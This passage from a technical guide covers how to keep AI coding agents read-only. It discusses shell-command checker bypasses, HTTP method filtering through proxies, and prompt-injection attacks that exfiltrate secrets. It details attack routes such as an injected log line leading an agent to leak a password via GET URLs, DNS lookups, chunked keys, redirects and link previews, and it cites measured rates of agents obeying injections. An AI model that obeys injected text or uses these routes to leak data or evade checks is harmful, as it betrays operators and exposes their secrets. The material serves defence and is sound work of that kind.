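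The survey tested five kinds of bypass. The most successful used ordinary programs with options that make them destructive, rather than exploiting how filters parse commands. Option specifications address this problem. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that filters that split a line into words did better than filters that match raw text, but still missed some nested commands and dangerous options. Adversa says Continue also has gaps in both areas.

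A GuardFall attack also requires the model to propose the command and the harness to be in a mode that runs commands without asking. Adversa found that models usually refuse a blunt request to delete files but are more likely to comply when the command is inside a project's build instructions. The amount of protection seems to depend heavily on the model. When Li put hostile text in a project's README file, one model caused the forbidden effect in all nine trials across two agents, and another did so in three of nine. An operator who chooses models by price could easily end up with a model like the first.

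Li's tests of the checkers themselves are larger than Adversa's. One set replays 33 published bypasses, and another has 405 combinations of shell syntax with an effect that the read-only policy forbids:

| Agent | Published bypasses allowed, out of 33 | Syntax combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 17 | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code | 21 | 54.6% |
| Cline | 21 | 44.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4.0% |
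| OpenCode | 10 | 3.7% |
| Continue | 2 | 3.7% |
| Codex | 7 | 3.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 1.5% |

The five agents at the bottom all build a syntax tree of the line, while Roo Code splits the text into words and rewrites parts of it, and Cline uses regular expressions. Proper parsing therefore appears to prevent most of these failures. Qwen Code is the exception, as it also builds a tree. Li attributes Qwen Code's result on the published bypasses to a fault in how it combines decisions. It detected the nested command and decided to ask, but an allow rule for the outer command could override that decision.

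Continue did well in both studies, but by default it allows shell commands when nobody is present, and attacks succeeded in Li's live tests of that mode. An operator who wants to run it unattended has to change this setting before relying on the checker.

Developers keep finding new cases. Li counted 171 security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about shell approval bypasses of every kind. OpenClaw accounts for 113, and ten better-known agents account for the other 58. OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect how closely people have examined it.

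*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026, both with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Mistral Vibe's parser missed a nested command that Bash uncovered only during expansion. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4, a month before the advisory. Roo Code removed redirections from the text before checking it, but it could remove too much and approve a different command from the one Bash ran. Its developers had archived the project in May 2026, so users will not get a fix.

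Roo Code has several more flaws of this type. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* reports that the tool's checker left one operator out of its list of separators. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* describes another case, in which the checker missed commands nested inside a variable expansion. People can still install Roo Code, and it will keep working after the updates end, so some will probably go on using it.

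### Parsing as the shell does, and asking when in doubt

SecurityWeek reports that the only long-term solution is for other agents to adopt a check like Continue's, which splits a command line as the shell would and converts it to a standard form before deciding whether to allow it. An agent should also ask for approval whenever the checker can't do this with confidence. An unattended agent has no one to ask, so it must refuse the command.

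The two halves depend on each other, since even a good parser has mistakes. In November 2026, Li found that the tree-sitter grammar for Bash could miss a second command in a line. This affected both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI because they use the same library. By then, Mistral Vibe was well past the version that fixed October's flaw. Li reported the new flaw to the developers and has withheld the details while they work on it. The "ask when in doubt" rule gave no protection because the parser returned a complete, ordinary-looking tree, with nothing in it to make the checker ask.

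Checkers also differ in how they treat commands they can't parse. CARE automatically refuses such a command only if the text contains a word from a list of high-risk terms. This reduces false alarms, but it brings back the weakness of a denylist for those commands. For a read-only agent, it is better for the harness to refuse every line it can't parse. The Qwen Code case suggests that no allow rule should be able to override such a refusal.

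Codex probably stopped so many read-only commands in Li's tests partly because it does not interpret redirections and variables. It could avoid some of these stops, because a redirection to `/dev/null` is harmless and easy to recognise.

### Running a program without a shell

A harness can also avoid the second parse. On Unix-like systems, a program can use the `execve` call to start another program directly, giving the operating system a path and a list of arguments. A tool built this way would take `["kubectl", "logs", "payments-1"]` instead of a line of text. If the model put `&&` or `>` into the list, `kubectl` would receive those characters as an ordinary argument and most likely report an error. The program receives the same list that the harness checked. The harness still has to know which options are safe, and the program may itself start other programs.

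Without a shell, the agent loses pipes, loops and every other shell feature. This might be tolerable for the payment service, because `kubectl` can limit a log to its last few lines on its own, though the agent would have to read more text to find the errors.

ShellPlan, the checker that Li built, keeps some of these features by doing the shell's work itself:

1. It translates the line into a plan, a tree of commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or `|`. Commands inside `$(...)` become smaller plans within it. If the line uses anything outside the supported subset, ShellPlan stops and asks.
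2. It checks every command in the tree, including nested ones. The name of each program must appear literally in the text, so a variable can't supply it.
3. It expands variables and wildcards itself, then checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It starts each program with `execve` and connects the pipes.

Li proves that if ShellPlan rejects a line, it runs none of the line's commands and opens none of the files the line redirects to. Li also proves that if ShellPlan accepts a line, each process it starts directly is either a command that passed the checks or one of a few fixed test commands of its own, and no part of the original text goes to a shell. The proof covers ShellPlan's own behaviour. A further result limits the files that the programs can write, but it assumes that those programs follow their specifications and that an attacker can't alter the software outside the project folder.

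ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's test sets. In a separate trial, ten models each worked through nine attack tasks under different defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 |
| A language model as judge | 6 |
| ShellPlan | 0 |

The model judge came fairly close but took about six seconds per task, while ShellPlan took roughly a thousandth of a second. Roo Code's checker was barely better than no checker, at least against attacks Li had chosen with such checkers in mind.

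Replacing the shell adds the risk of slightly different results. In one set of recorded agent sessions, the output of all 343 commands that ShellPlan accepted matched Bash's exactly, but Li found two mismatches elsewhere. Although a wrong result is less alarming than a forbidden write, it could still mislead an agent diagnosing a fault.

Strands Shell reimplements the commands as well as the shell. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* explains that the shell never starts another program or makes a system call on a command's behalf. Every attempt to read a file, contact an address or use a login goes through a single component, the Kernel, which applies the operator's policy. A new shell has no files, network access or logins until the operator adds them. The Kernel checks each operation when it happens, however the agent wrote the command, so chained commands need no special treatment.

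An operator can give the agent a folder in two ways. In `copy` mode, the agent works on a snapshot in memory and can't change the originals. In `direct` mode, its changes reach the real files. The configuration file defaults to `copy`, but the Python and Node.js interfaces default to `direct`, so anyone building a read-only agent in code should set the mode explicitly.

Strands Agents describes the shell as a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox. The shell runs in the same process as the program that uses it, so it cannot stop an attacker who exploits a memory error in the shell's code. Strands Agents recommends adding a container or virtual machine when running hostile code.

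For many read-only agents, the bigger limitation is that Strands Shell can't run software installed on the machine, such as `kubectl` and `gh`. The payment-service agent would have to send web requests to the cluster for its logs and to GitHub for its pull requests.

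## Limiting web requests to methods that read

An agent that sends web requests itself, instead of running `kubectl` or `gh`, gives the harness something simpler to check. Every HTTP request starts with a method, a single word for the kind of action the client wants. This request asks the status API about the payment service:

```http
GET /v1/services/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: status.acme.example
```

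A filter can check a request's method, such as `GET`, against a short list of permitted methods, which is much easier than parsing a shell command. But whether the request changes anything depends on the server.

### What makes a method safe

The IETF, the organisation that publishes the internet's technical standards, defines safe methods in section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110, the HTTP standard. A method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Four of the standard's eight methods are safe:

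| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content at an address | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same as GET, but without the content itself | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | A description of how the client may communicate with the address | Yes | Yes |
| TRACE | An echo of the request, for testing | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Whatever processing the address defines | No | No |
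| PUT | New content in place of the old | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of the content | No | Yes |
| CONNECT | A tunnel to another server | No | No |

The last column matters because people confuse safety with idempotence. Let e(s) be the state a request is intended to leave the server in when the server starts in state s. A request is safe if e(s) = s for every s, and idempotent if e(e(s)) = e(s) for every s, meaning that sending it twice has the same intended effect as sending it once. Every safe request is therefore idempotent, but some idempotent requests are not safe. Deleting a record twice has the same intended effect as deleting it once, so an operator who allowed all idempotent methods would let the agent delete records.

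Both definitions describe what the client requests. What the server does is a separate function, a(s), and the protocol doesn't force a(s) to equal e(s). The IETF accepts some differences. Most servers add a line to a log after every request, and following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, these effects are acceptable because the client didn't request them and can't be held accountable for them. But for the operator of a payment system, a deleted record is a problem no matter who is accountable.

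One stated purpose of distinguishing safe from unsafe methods is to let crawlers and page preloaders fetch pages without risking harm. Another is to let a client restrict automated use of unsafe methods when processing untrusted content, which is close to what the operator of a read-only agent wants.

### QUERY, a safe method with a body

With GET, the whole query has to fit in the address. Long addresses can exceed the limits of systems along the way, and servers tend to log addresses. A GET request can carry a body, but the standard gives that body no general meaning, and some servers reject such requests. Developers therefore often send complicated searches by POST.

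*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for this case. QUERY carries its question in the body, as POST does, but the standard defines it as safe and idempotent. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) calls it the first new standard method since PATCH (2010), which changes part of a resource. A server can announce support for QUERY with the `Accept-Query` response header.

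QUERY would make method filters more useful, because a filter could allow searches without allowing POST, but servers and filters have to support it first. The read-only settings of Codex cloud and NVIDIA's OpenShell, described below, permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. They block QUERY, as well as TRACE, which an agent is unlikely to need.

### A limit in the fetch tool

The simplest place to limit HTTP methods is in the tool that sends the request. For example, the fetch tool in Docker's agent only sends GET requests. An operator who needs another method can add Docker's separate API tool, which turns particular HTTP endpoints into named tools, so the operator defines each exception in advance.

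This limit applies only to the fetch tool. An agent that also has a shell can run `curl`, which bypasses the tool. `curl` sends a GET by default, but one option sets a different method, and several others attach data, which usually turns the request into a POST or PUT.

An operator might try to cover `curl` with a shell rule. Anthropic calls such rules fragile and gives the example `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which someone might write to limit `curl` to GitHub. The rule fails to match if the command:

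- puts an option before the address
- uses `https` instead of `http`
- requests a short link that redirects to GitHub
- keeps the address in a variable.

The pattern has a space after the final slash, so under Claude Code's matching rules it doesn't even cover pages below GitHub's home page. These misses only cause unnecessary prompts or refusals in an allow rule, but in a deny rule each one would let a request through.

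The rule is also too loose for a read-only agent because the star matches any options after the address, including those that change the method, attach data or overwrite a local file with the response. A strict specification like the one described earlier for `kubectl get` could rule these out, but it would have to account for `curl`'s configuration files, which can supply options that don't appear in the command.

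Anthropic suggests denying `curl`, `wget` and similar programs in the shell and letting the agent use the `WebFetch` tool for named domains. Since deny rules can miss other forms of a command, it also recommends using the sandbox's list of permitted hosts. However, an allow rule such as `WebFetch(domain:status.acme.example)` also adds that host to the sandbox's list, so programs in the shell can contact it too. The rule doesn't limit which HTTP methods those programs can use. If the status API accepts POST, an operator who meant only to let the agent read pages may also have let it make changes.

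### A limit on the whole environment

A limit set outside the agent's tools can cover the fetch tool, `curl` and any script the agent writes. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes one for Codex cloud, the hosted version of Codex. The agent has no internet access by default. An operator can turn it on for a list of domains and can also restrict all requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. These restrictions don't apply to setup scripts, which run with full internet access before the agent starts.

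OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report on GitHub that contains hidden instructions. The instructions get the agent to run a command that sends the project's last commit message to an outsider's server. The command uses POST, so the method limit would stop it. But an attacker could put the same text in the URL of a GET request, so the domain list is still necessary.

As OpenAI documents it, the setting is all or nothing, so it cannot permit POST just for one harmless search on one host. An operator who needs such an exception can use an egress proxy, a relay that all outgoing requests must pass through, with rules for particular addresses.

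Several tools can restrict web requests by method. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, has rules that can specify the host, port, method, path and calling program. Coder's *Rules engine documentation* describes an agent firewall with rules for method, domain and path. The open-source tool httpjail refuses every request by default and lets the operator write the rule as a JavaScript expression, such as one that requires both a certain host and the GET method.

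### One request through the proxy

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* sends a GET and a POST to GitHub through OpenShell, using a policy that gives `curl` read-only access to `api.github.com`. The proxy handles the GET in five steps:

1. `curl` uses the CONNECT method to ask the proxy for a tunnel to `api.github.com` on port 443.
2. The proxy looks for a policy entry that lists both this destination and the program making the request. If there is none, it answers with the error code 403.
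3. The proxy detects TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and ends the encrypted connection itself so that it can read the request inside.
4. It compares the request's method and path with the rules in the entry. The `read-only` setting stands for GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.
5. The request matches, so the proxy forwards it to GitHub and returns the answer.

The POST, which tries to open an issue in a public project, passes the first three steps because the host and program are both permitted, but it fails at step 4. The proxy returns a 403 with a message that gives the method and path, and logs the same details. CONNECT is not a safe method, but the proxy has to accept it to set up the tunnel. The proxy applies the method limit to the requests inside the tunnel.

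The third step is essential because HTTPS encryption hides the method and path from anything between the client and server. Google Cloud's *Rule evaluation order* describes a related limit in its own network rules. An operator can't allow plain TCP traffic (the raw connection under HTTP) to a host while forbidding one kind of HTTP request, because the TCP traffic may contain a POST.

Decryption works only if programs accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's. On macOS, `curl` accepts httpjail's certificate through an environment variable. Programs written in the Go language, which include `gh` and `kubectl`, ignore that variable and, according to httpjail, can't connect until the operator installs the certificate in the system's keychain.

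A proxy can't inspect a connection this way if the program proves its identity with its own certificate, as `kubectl` does on some clusters, because a proxy that decrypts the connection can't pass that proof along. For such cases, OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting turns decryption off. The operator then loses the method check and has to rely on the limits of the agent's account.

It's also easy to switch the check off by accident. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, connections to an endpoint with no `protocol` field go through without inspection. If the `enforcement` field is set to `audit`, the proxy logs violations but doesn't block them, which is useful while an operator is working out the rules. A preset can also turn the check off. In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running agents in OpenShell, the "Personal" tier has a mandatory preset that opens the web's two standard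 ports, and NVIDIA says OpenShell doesn't restrict the method or path of that traffic.

### GET requests that change something

Even a perfectly enforced limit fails if the server changes something in response to a GET. The IETF's example is a web editor that puts actions in its addresses, such as `page?do=delete`. The HTTP standard requires the owner of such a page to disable the action for safe methods, but some owners don't.

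In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post by the software company 37signals, reported that pages were disappearing from the company's new product, Backpack. Backpack used ordinary links for deletion, and the accelerator was in effect clicking all of them. The post warned that a script asking users to confirm a deletion would not help, because the accelerator ignored such scripts and followed the link anyway.

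*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported complaints about deleted accounts in two of the company's products. Another user found that the accelerator kept logging him out of his email, apparently by following the sign-out link. Google had tried to avoid such accidents by skipping links with a question mark in the address, assuming that links that perform actions usually have one. The president of 37signals conceded that deletion should technically have used buttons instead of links, but argued that Google should have expected sites to depart from the standard.

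*Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) pointed out that the HTTP standard at the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything besides retrieval, a phrase that leaves room for valid exceptions in IETF documents. RFC 9110 now says that the owner "MUST" disable unsafe actions. This makes the owner at fault if a GET request changes something, but an old internal tool that nobody has updated may still allow it.

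The accelerator did so much damage partly because it ran on the user's own computer and could reach pages that required a login. Search engines had followed links for years without causing this problem because they had no login. An agent that uses an employee's login can reach the same kind of pages as the accelerator. It is less likely to cause damage by accident, because it chooses which links to follow and can read the word "delete", but an attacker can use prompt injection to choose the link for it.

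Method-override headers can also get a write past a filter that checks the method. Some web forms and old firewalls can send only GET and POST, so some servers accept a header, commonly `X-HTTP-Method-Override`, that tells them to treat the request as another method. The filter checks the method at the start of the request, but the server acts on the one in the header. This conflicts with RFC 9110, which lets a header refine the meaning of a request only if the result doesn't contradict the method. Many servers honour the header only on POST, so a strict GET limit usually avoids the problem.

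Docker's fetch tool prevents this because the model can't set headers on a request. OpenShell's HTTP rules can match the method, path and address parameters, but NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists no field for headers. An operator who relies on OpenShell should therefore make sure that method overrides are turned off on the server.

WebSockets are another exception. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. It begins with a GET request, but the messages that follow have no method, and one could well be an instruction to change something. OpenShell can treat WebSocket endpoints separately, and its read-only setting for them permits only the opening request.

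### Reads that need POST

The opposite error is to block a request that only reads. This is mostly a nuisance, but it can make an agent useless for some jobs, and an operator may then allow POST everywhere.

GraphQL is probably the most important case for a coding agent. It is a language for requesting data from a server, and clients usually send every request by POST to a single address. Queries, which read data, and mutations, which change it, then have the same method and path, so a proxy can distinguish them only by the request body. `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` use GitHub's GraphQL interface. A proxy that allowed only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS to GitHub would therefore block both commands, which are among the few things the payment-service agent is supposed to do.

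OpenShell can parse the body instead. For an endpoint marked `protocol: graphql`, it determines whether each operation is a query or a mutation and which top-level fields the operation requests. An allow rule with a list of fields applies only if every requested field is on the list, while a deny rule applies if any of them is. If any operation in a request is malformed or forbidden, the proxy refuses the whole request. A request that sends only the identifier of a query stored on the server doesn't show what the query does, so the proxy refuses it unless the operator has registered that query.

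For the payment-service agent, the part of the policy that covers pull requests could be short:

```yaml
- protocol: graphql
  host: api.github.com
  path: "/graphql"
  port: 443
  access: read-only
  enforcement: enforce
```

On a GraphQL endpoint, `read-only` permits only queries. This also relies on a convention, since GitHub's server has to keep its queries free of side effects. GitHub is more likely to do this than a small internal service is.

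Git has the same difficulty. When `git` fetches new commits over HTTPS, it first sends a GET to learn which branches the server has. It then sends a POST to an address ending in `git-upload-pack`, listing the commits it needs. The name refers to the server uploading commits to the client. A push sends its POST to `git-receive-pack` instead. NVIDIA's sample rules make an exception for POSTs to `git-upload-pack`, so an agent can fetch code but not push it. Codex cloud's method limit has no such exception, so an agent under it probably can't fetch from most hosting sites after setup.

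Many search interfaces also use POST. Elasticsearch, a search engine for logs and other records, accepts its more complicated searches in the body of a POST request. Reschke and colleagues note that without specific knowledge of the server, nobody can tell that such a request only reads data. A proxy doesn't have that knowledge, so the operator has to supply it.

### A policy for the status API

Suppose the status API from the failing-service example has addresses for the health of each service and for past incidents. It also has an incident search, which takes a long list of conditions and accepts them only by POST. In OpenShell, the policy could look like this:

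```yaml
network_policies:
  status_api:
    name: status-api-readonly
    endpoints:
      - host: status.acme.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/v1/services/**"
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/v1/incidents/**"
          - allow:
              method: POST
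              path: "/v1/incidents/search"
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/curl }
```

In a path, `*` stands for one segment between slashes and `**` for any number of them. The rule for POST contains neither, so it covers exactly one address. These are the results for six requests:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /v1/services/payments` | Forward | The first rule covers it |
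| `POST /v1/incidents/search` | Forward | The exception covers it |
| `POST /v1/incidents` | Refuse | It would create an incident, and no rule allows POST there |
| `DELETE /v1/incidents/812` | Refuse | No rule allows DELETE |
| `GET /v1/admin/restart` | Refuse | The method is permitted, but the path isn't |
| `QUERY /v1/incidents/search` | Refuse | No rule allows QUERY |

The fifth row is the reason to list paths instead of using the `read-only` setting, which would permit GET on every path. If a developer has built a restart link that works by GET, the agent can't reach it unless it is under one of the two permitted groups of addresses. The operator still has to check that neither group contains a link that makes changes through GET.

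The POST exception needs more careful checking than the GET rules because the method no longer indicates whether the server will only read data. The operator should confirm that the search doesn't save anything that matters and that the server ignores method-override headers at that address. If the server accepts those headers, it could carry out a deletion that the proxy allowed as a search. If the API later supports QUERY, the operator can replace the exception with a rule for that method, provided the proxy recognises it.

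The harness also needs an allow rule for `curl`, which `dontAsk` refuses under the earlier rule file. This policy makes that rule much less risky, because the proxy checks each request however the agent wrote the command. The proxy can't stop `curl` from overwriting a local file with a response, but OpenShell's separate file rules can if they make the relevant folders read-only.

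## Prompt injection and data leaks through permitted reads

Even if every limit described so far worked perfectly, an agent limited to read commands and GET requests could still leak private data. The agent chooses the URL it requests, so it can send data to the server by putting it in the URL, and servers commonly log the URLs they receive.

### Four permitted steps that leak a password

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes three conditions that together expose an agent to this kind of theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The agent reads text that outsiders can write, it has access to private data, and it can send something to the outside. The payment-service agent meets the first two by design. Suppose its operator also lets it fetch public web pages with GET, so that it can look up error messages. An attack could then go like this:

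1. An outsider sends the payment service a malformed request that contains an instruction. The service copies the text into its log, as it does with any bad request.
2. The agent reads the log with `kubectl logs`. The instruction tells it to diagnose the error by submitting the service's settings to a certain web page.
3. The agent runs `kubectl describe` on the service's pod. The output includes a database password that someone had set as an environment variable.
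4. The agent requests the page, with the settings in the address. The outsider finds the password in their own server's log.

The allow rules cover both `kubectl` commands, the web request is a GET, and nothing in the cluster changes, so neither the command lists nor the method filter would block any of these steps.

The password can leak even if the agent never connects to the outsider's web server. Before a program can contact a host by name, it must look up the host's numerical address using DNS, the internet's directory of names. The lookup normally reaches a name server chosen by the domain's owner, so if the agent looks up a name that contains the password, that server receives the password. A name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough for most passwords and many keys. A method filter doesn't check the lookup, because it happens before any HTTP request and many programs besides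 web clients can trigger one.

Flaws in a command list can also expose data. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an overly broad default allowlist in Claude Code let the agent read files and send their contents over the network without the user's confirmation, until Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker can leak data through an agent's web requests under conditions that favour the attacker. They asked an agent to summarise a web page and hid an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The instruction told the agent to send an API key, which was already in its context, to the attacker's server. The agent sent that server at least one request in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and none in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked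 normal, so someone who read only the answer would have missed the leak.

The agent in this experiment ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, with almost no instructions of its own, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would obey. The finding about harmless answers probably applies better to commercial agents, because nothing requires an agent to mention every request it made.

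### How often injections succeed against coding agents

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They put hostile instructions into coding-rules files, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code, and then asked for routine changes to a project. The 314 instructions ranged from listing environment variables to creating user accounts. Both editors ran every command without asking.

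Cursor, choosing its own model, carried out 66.9% to 84.1% of the instructions, depending on the project. The rates by goal are more useful for judging a read-only agent. Instructions to explore the system, which mostly involve reading, succeeded 91.1% of the time. Instructions to obtain credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time, and those to send data out 55.6%, though there were only nine of the latter.

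The researchers counted some partial successes, but in a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the attacker wanted. A bigger caveat is that an agent expects to find instructions in a rules file, which gives them an authority that text in a log line lacks. The wording also mattered a lot. In a smaller test, removing much of the text that presented the command as a mandatory first step reduced the successes from 15 out of 20 to one or none.

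Newer models do much better against known attacks. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks selected from public competitions, covering coding, other tools and control of a computer's screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, both from September, report results on slightly different versions of it. Anthropic also reports a test in which an attacking program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the program on those same scenarios.

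| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic model choice (2025) | Hostile rules files, five projects | 66.9–84.1% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Hostile rules files, one project | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
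| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, each attempt | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with injection filters | Trained attacker, each attempt | 12.80% |

The two Anthropic results differ so much partly because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack. In addition, when a safety classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1. All the trained attacker's successes in the test without filters came from the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Operators get both models, however, so the relevant figures for this test are 56.87% and 12.80%.

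Someone who can put one line in the payment service's log can usually put thousands there, so even a low success rate per attempt can leave a high overall risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is about 63%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts aren't independent, and an injection that fails in one wording will tend to fail in similar ones.

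Leaks also happen without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, using a policy that tells the agent when to ask for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.5% of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8.8%. OpenAI designed these tasks to make mistakes likely, so the rates in normal work should be lower.

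### Warning the model and filtering text

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Lan and colleagues tested each defence 30 times against the attack that had worked best. An instruction never to obey web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the web content as untrusted with special tags made no difference by itself, and using both reduced the rate to 56.7%. Both would probably work better with a stronger model, but the result again depends on the model's behaviour.

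A filter can instead look for hostile instructions in incoming text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of this approach because the best attacks now resemble a con artist's messages to an employee. Detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI gives the example of an email about restructuring that asked for an employee's details to be submitted to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked against ChatGPT half the time in 2025 testing.

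Anthropic's results suggest that such filters are still worth having, because they reduced the trained attacker's success rate by more than three quarters. But over repeated attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters.

Filters on outgoing text look for the secret itself. One that Lan and colleagues tested measures how random a value in an address looks, using its Shannon entropy:

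H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the value's characters that match its i-th distinct character. The filter blocks values longer than ten characters with H above 4, since typical API keys score between 4.5 and 5.5. But a value with n characters can't score higher than log₂ n, so the filter can't block values of 16 characters or fewer. It would also miss the paper's example key, which has 20 characters and scores about 3.85.

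An attacker can exploit this by having the agent send a key in several pieces. When Lan and colleagues used this method, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable private data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The attack also failed more often because the small model had trouble following the longer instructions.

No data got past the entropy filter in the experiment, but this is weak evidence that the filter works, because the agent never tried to send any in the 30 runs with the filter. Without a defence, it tried every time. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a filter is active. They don't explain how the model could detect the filter, so something else in the set-up may have caused the change.

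### Lists of permitted destinations

A destination allowlist names the hosts that an agent may contact. In the same experiment, an allowlist blocked all 30 attempts to send data out, but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. In practice, the weak point is usually a host that belongs on the list but lets outsiders receive data through it.

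Willison collects several cases in which security researchers demonstrated this:

| Product | Permitted host | How the data reached an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | The researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A service for testing web requests | The service shows its users the requests they receive |
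| Superhuman, January 2026 | Google Docs | A form on the same host saved data from a GET request |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |

Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links its agent generates, and Superhuman also issued a fix. Allowing only GET requests would probably have stopped the Claude Cowork upload, since uploads normally use POST or PUT. It would not have stopped the other three cases, where loading an address was enough to leak the data.

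To decide whether a host belongs on the list, an operator can imagine two requests to the host that differ only in the secret they contain. The host is safe in this respect if no outsider could ever tell them apart. The company's status API passes as long as outsiders can't read its logs or pages. A site where anyone can create a form fails. A site that shows users how often others visit their pages also fails, though it leaks the secret more slowly.

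Ready-made lists aren't filtered by this test. OpenAI's Codex cloud offers a preset of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, including `google.com`, `github.com` and several other large sites where outsiders can store content. If the `google.com` entry also covers Google's subdomains, it covers the host from the Superhuman case. The preset makes sense for an agent that installs software packages, but an agent that investigates a payment service needs very little of it.

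Attackers can also exploit redirects. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many reputable sites have links that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. If a tool checks only the first address, an attacker can route a request through a permitted site to their own server. The tool has to check each address in the chain before following it. This is easier for an egress proxy when the agent's client follows redirects itself, because each hop is then a new request through the proxy.

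Some leaks avoid the agent's network limits because another program sends the request. PromptArmor, a security company, describes this happening in chat apps such as Slack and Telegram when people use them to talk to an agent. An injected instruction gets the agent to include a link containing private data in its reply. The app then fetches the link to show a preview, which leaks the data before anyone clicks. Willison reports a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could load an image from an outsider's server and leak data in the image's address.

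The payment-service agent would be exposed to this leak if it posted its findings to the engineers' chat channel. The method filter and the destination list would not prevent it, but the operator could turn off link previews in the channel or remove links to unknown hosts from the agent's reports.

### Fetching only addresses already seen in public

People who use an agent for general research can't list every site it might need. In January 2026, OpenAI described a check for this situation in ChatGPT and related products. It considers the exact address and ignores the reputation of the site:

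1. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses on the public web, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the harness looks for the same address in the crawler's index.
3. If it is there, the agent may load it.
4. If not, the harness either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

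An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. An address with a user's password at the end almost certainly isn't in the index of public addresses, so the agent can't quietly load it. This blocks the simplest leak even when the site is on a list of allowed destinations.

It doesn't block every leak, because the agent's choice of public addresses can convey information. As Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains, an attacker with enough indexed pages can assign each one a meaning and have the agent visit them in an order that spells out the data. A choice among N addresses conveys at most log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits per visit, so a random 128-bit key would take at least 25 visits. With 4,096 addresses, it would take at least 11. This is slower and more conspicuous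 than a single request, but 25 page loads are not many for an agent doing research.

Embrace The Red suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, or saving each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no request. Either would interfere with a code that reuses addresses. The blog warns that the check helps only where OpenAI's developers remember to use it. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's apps for macOS and iOS.

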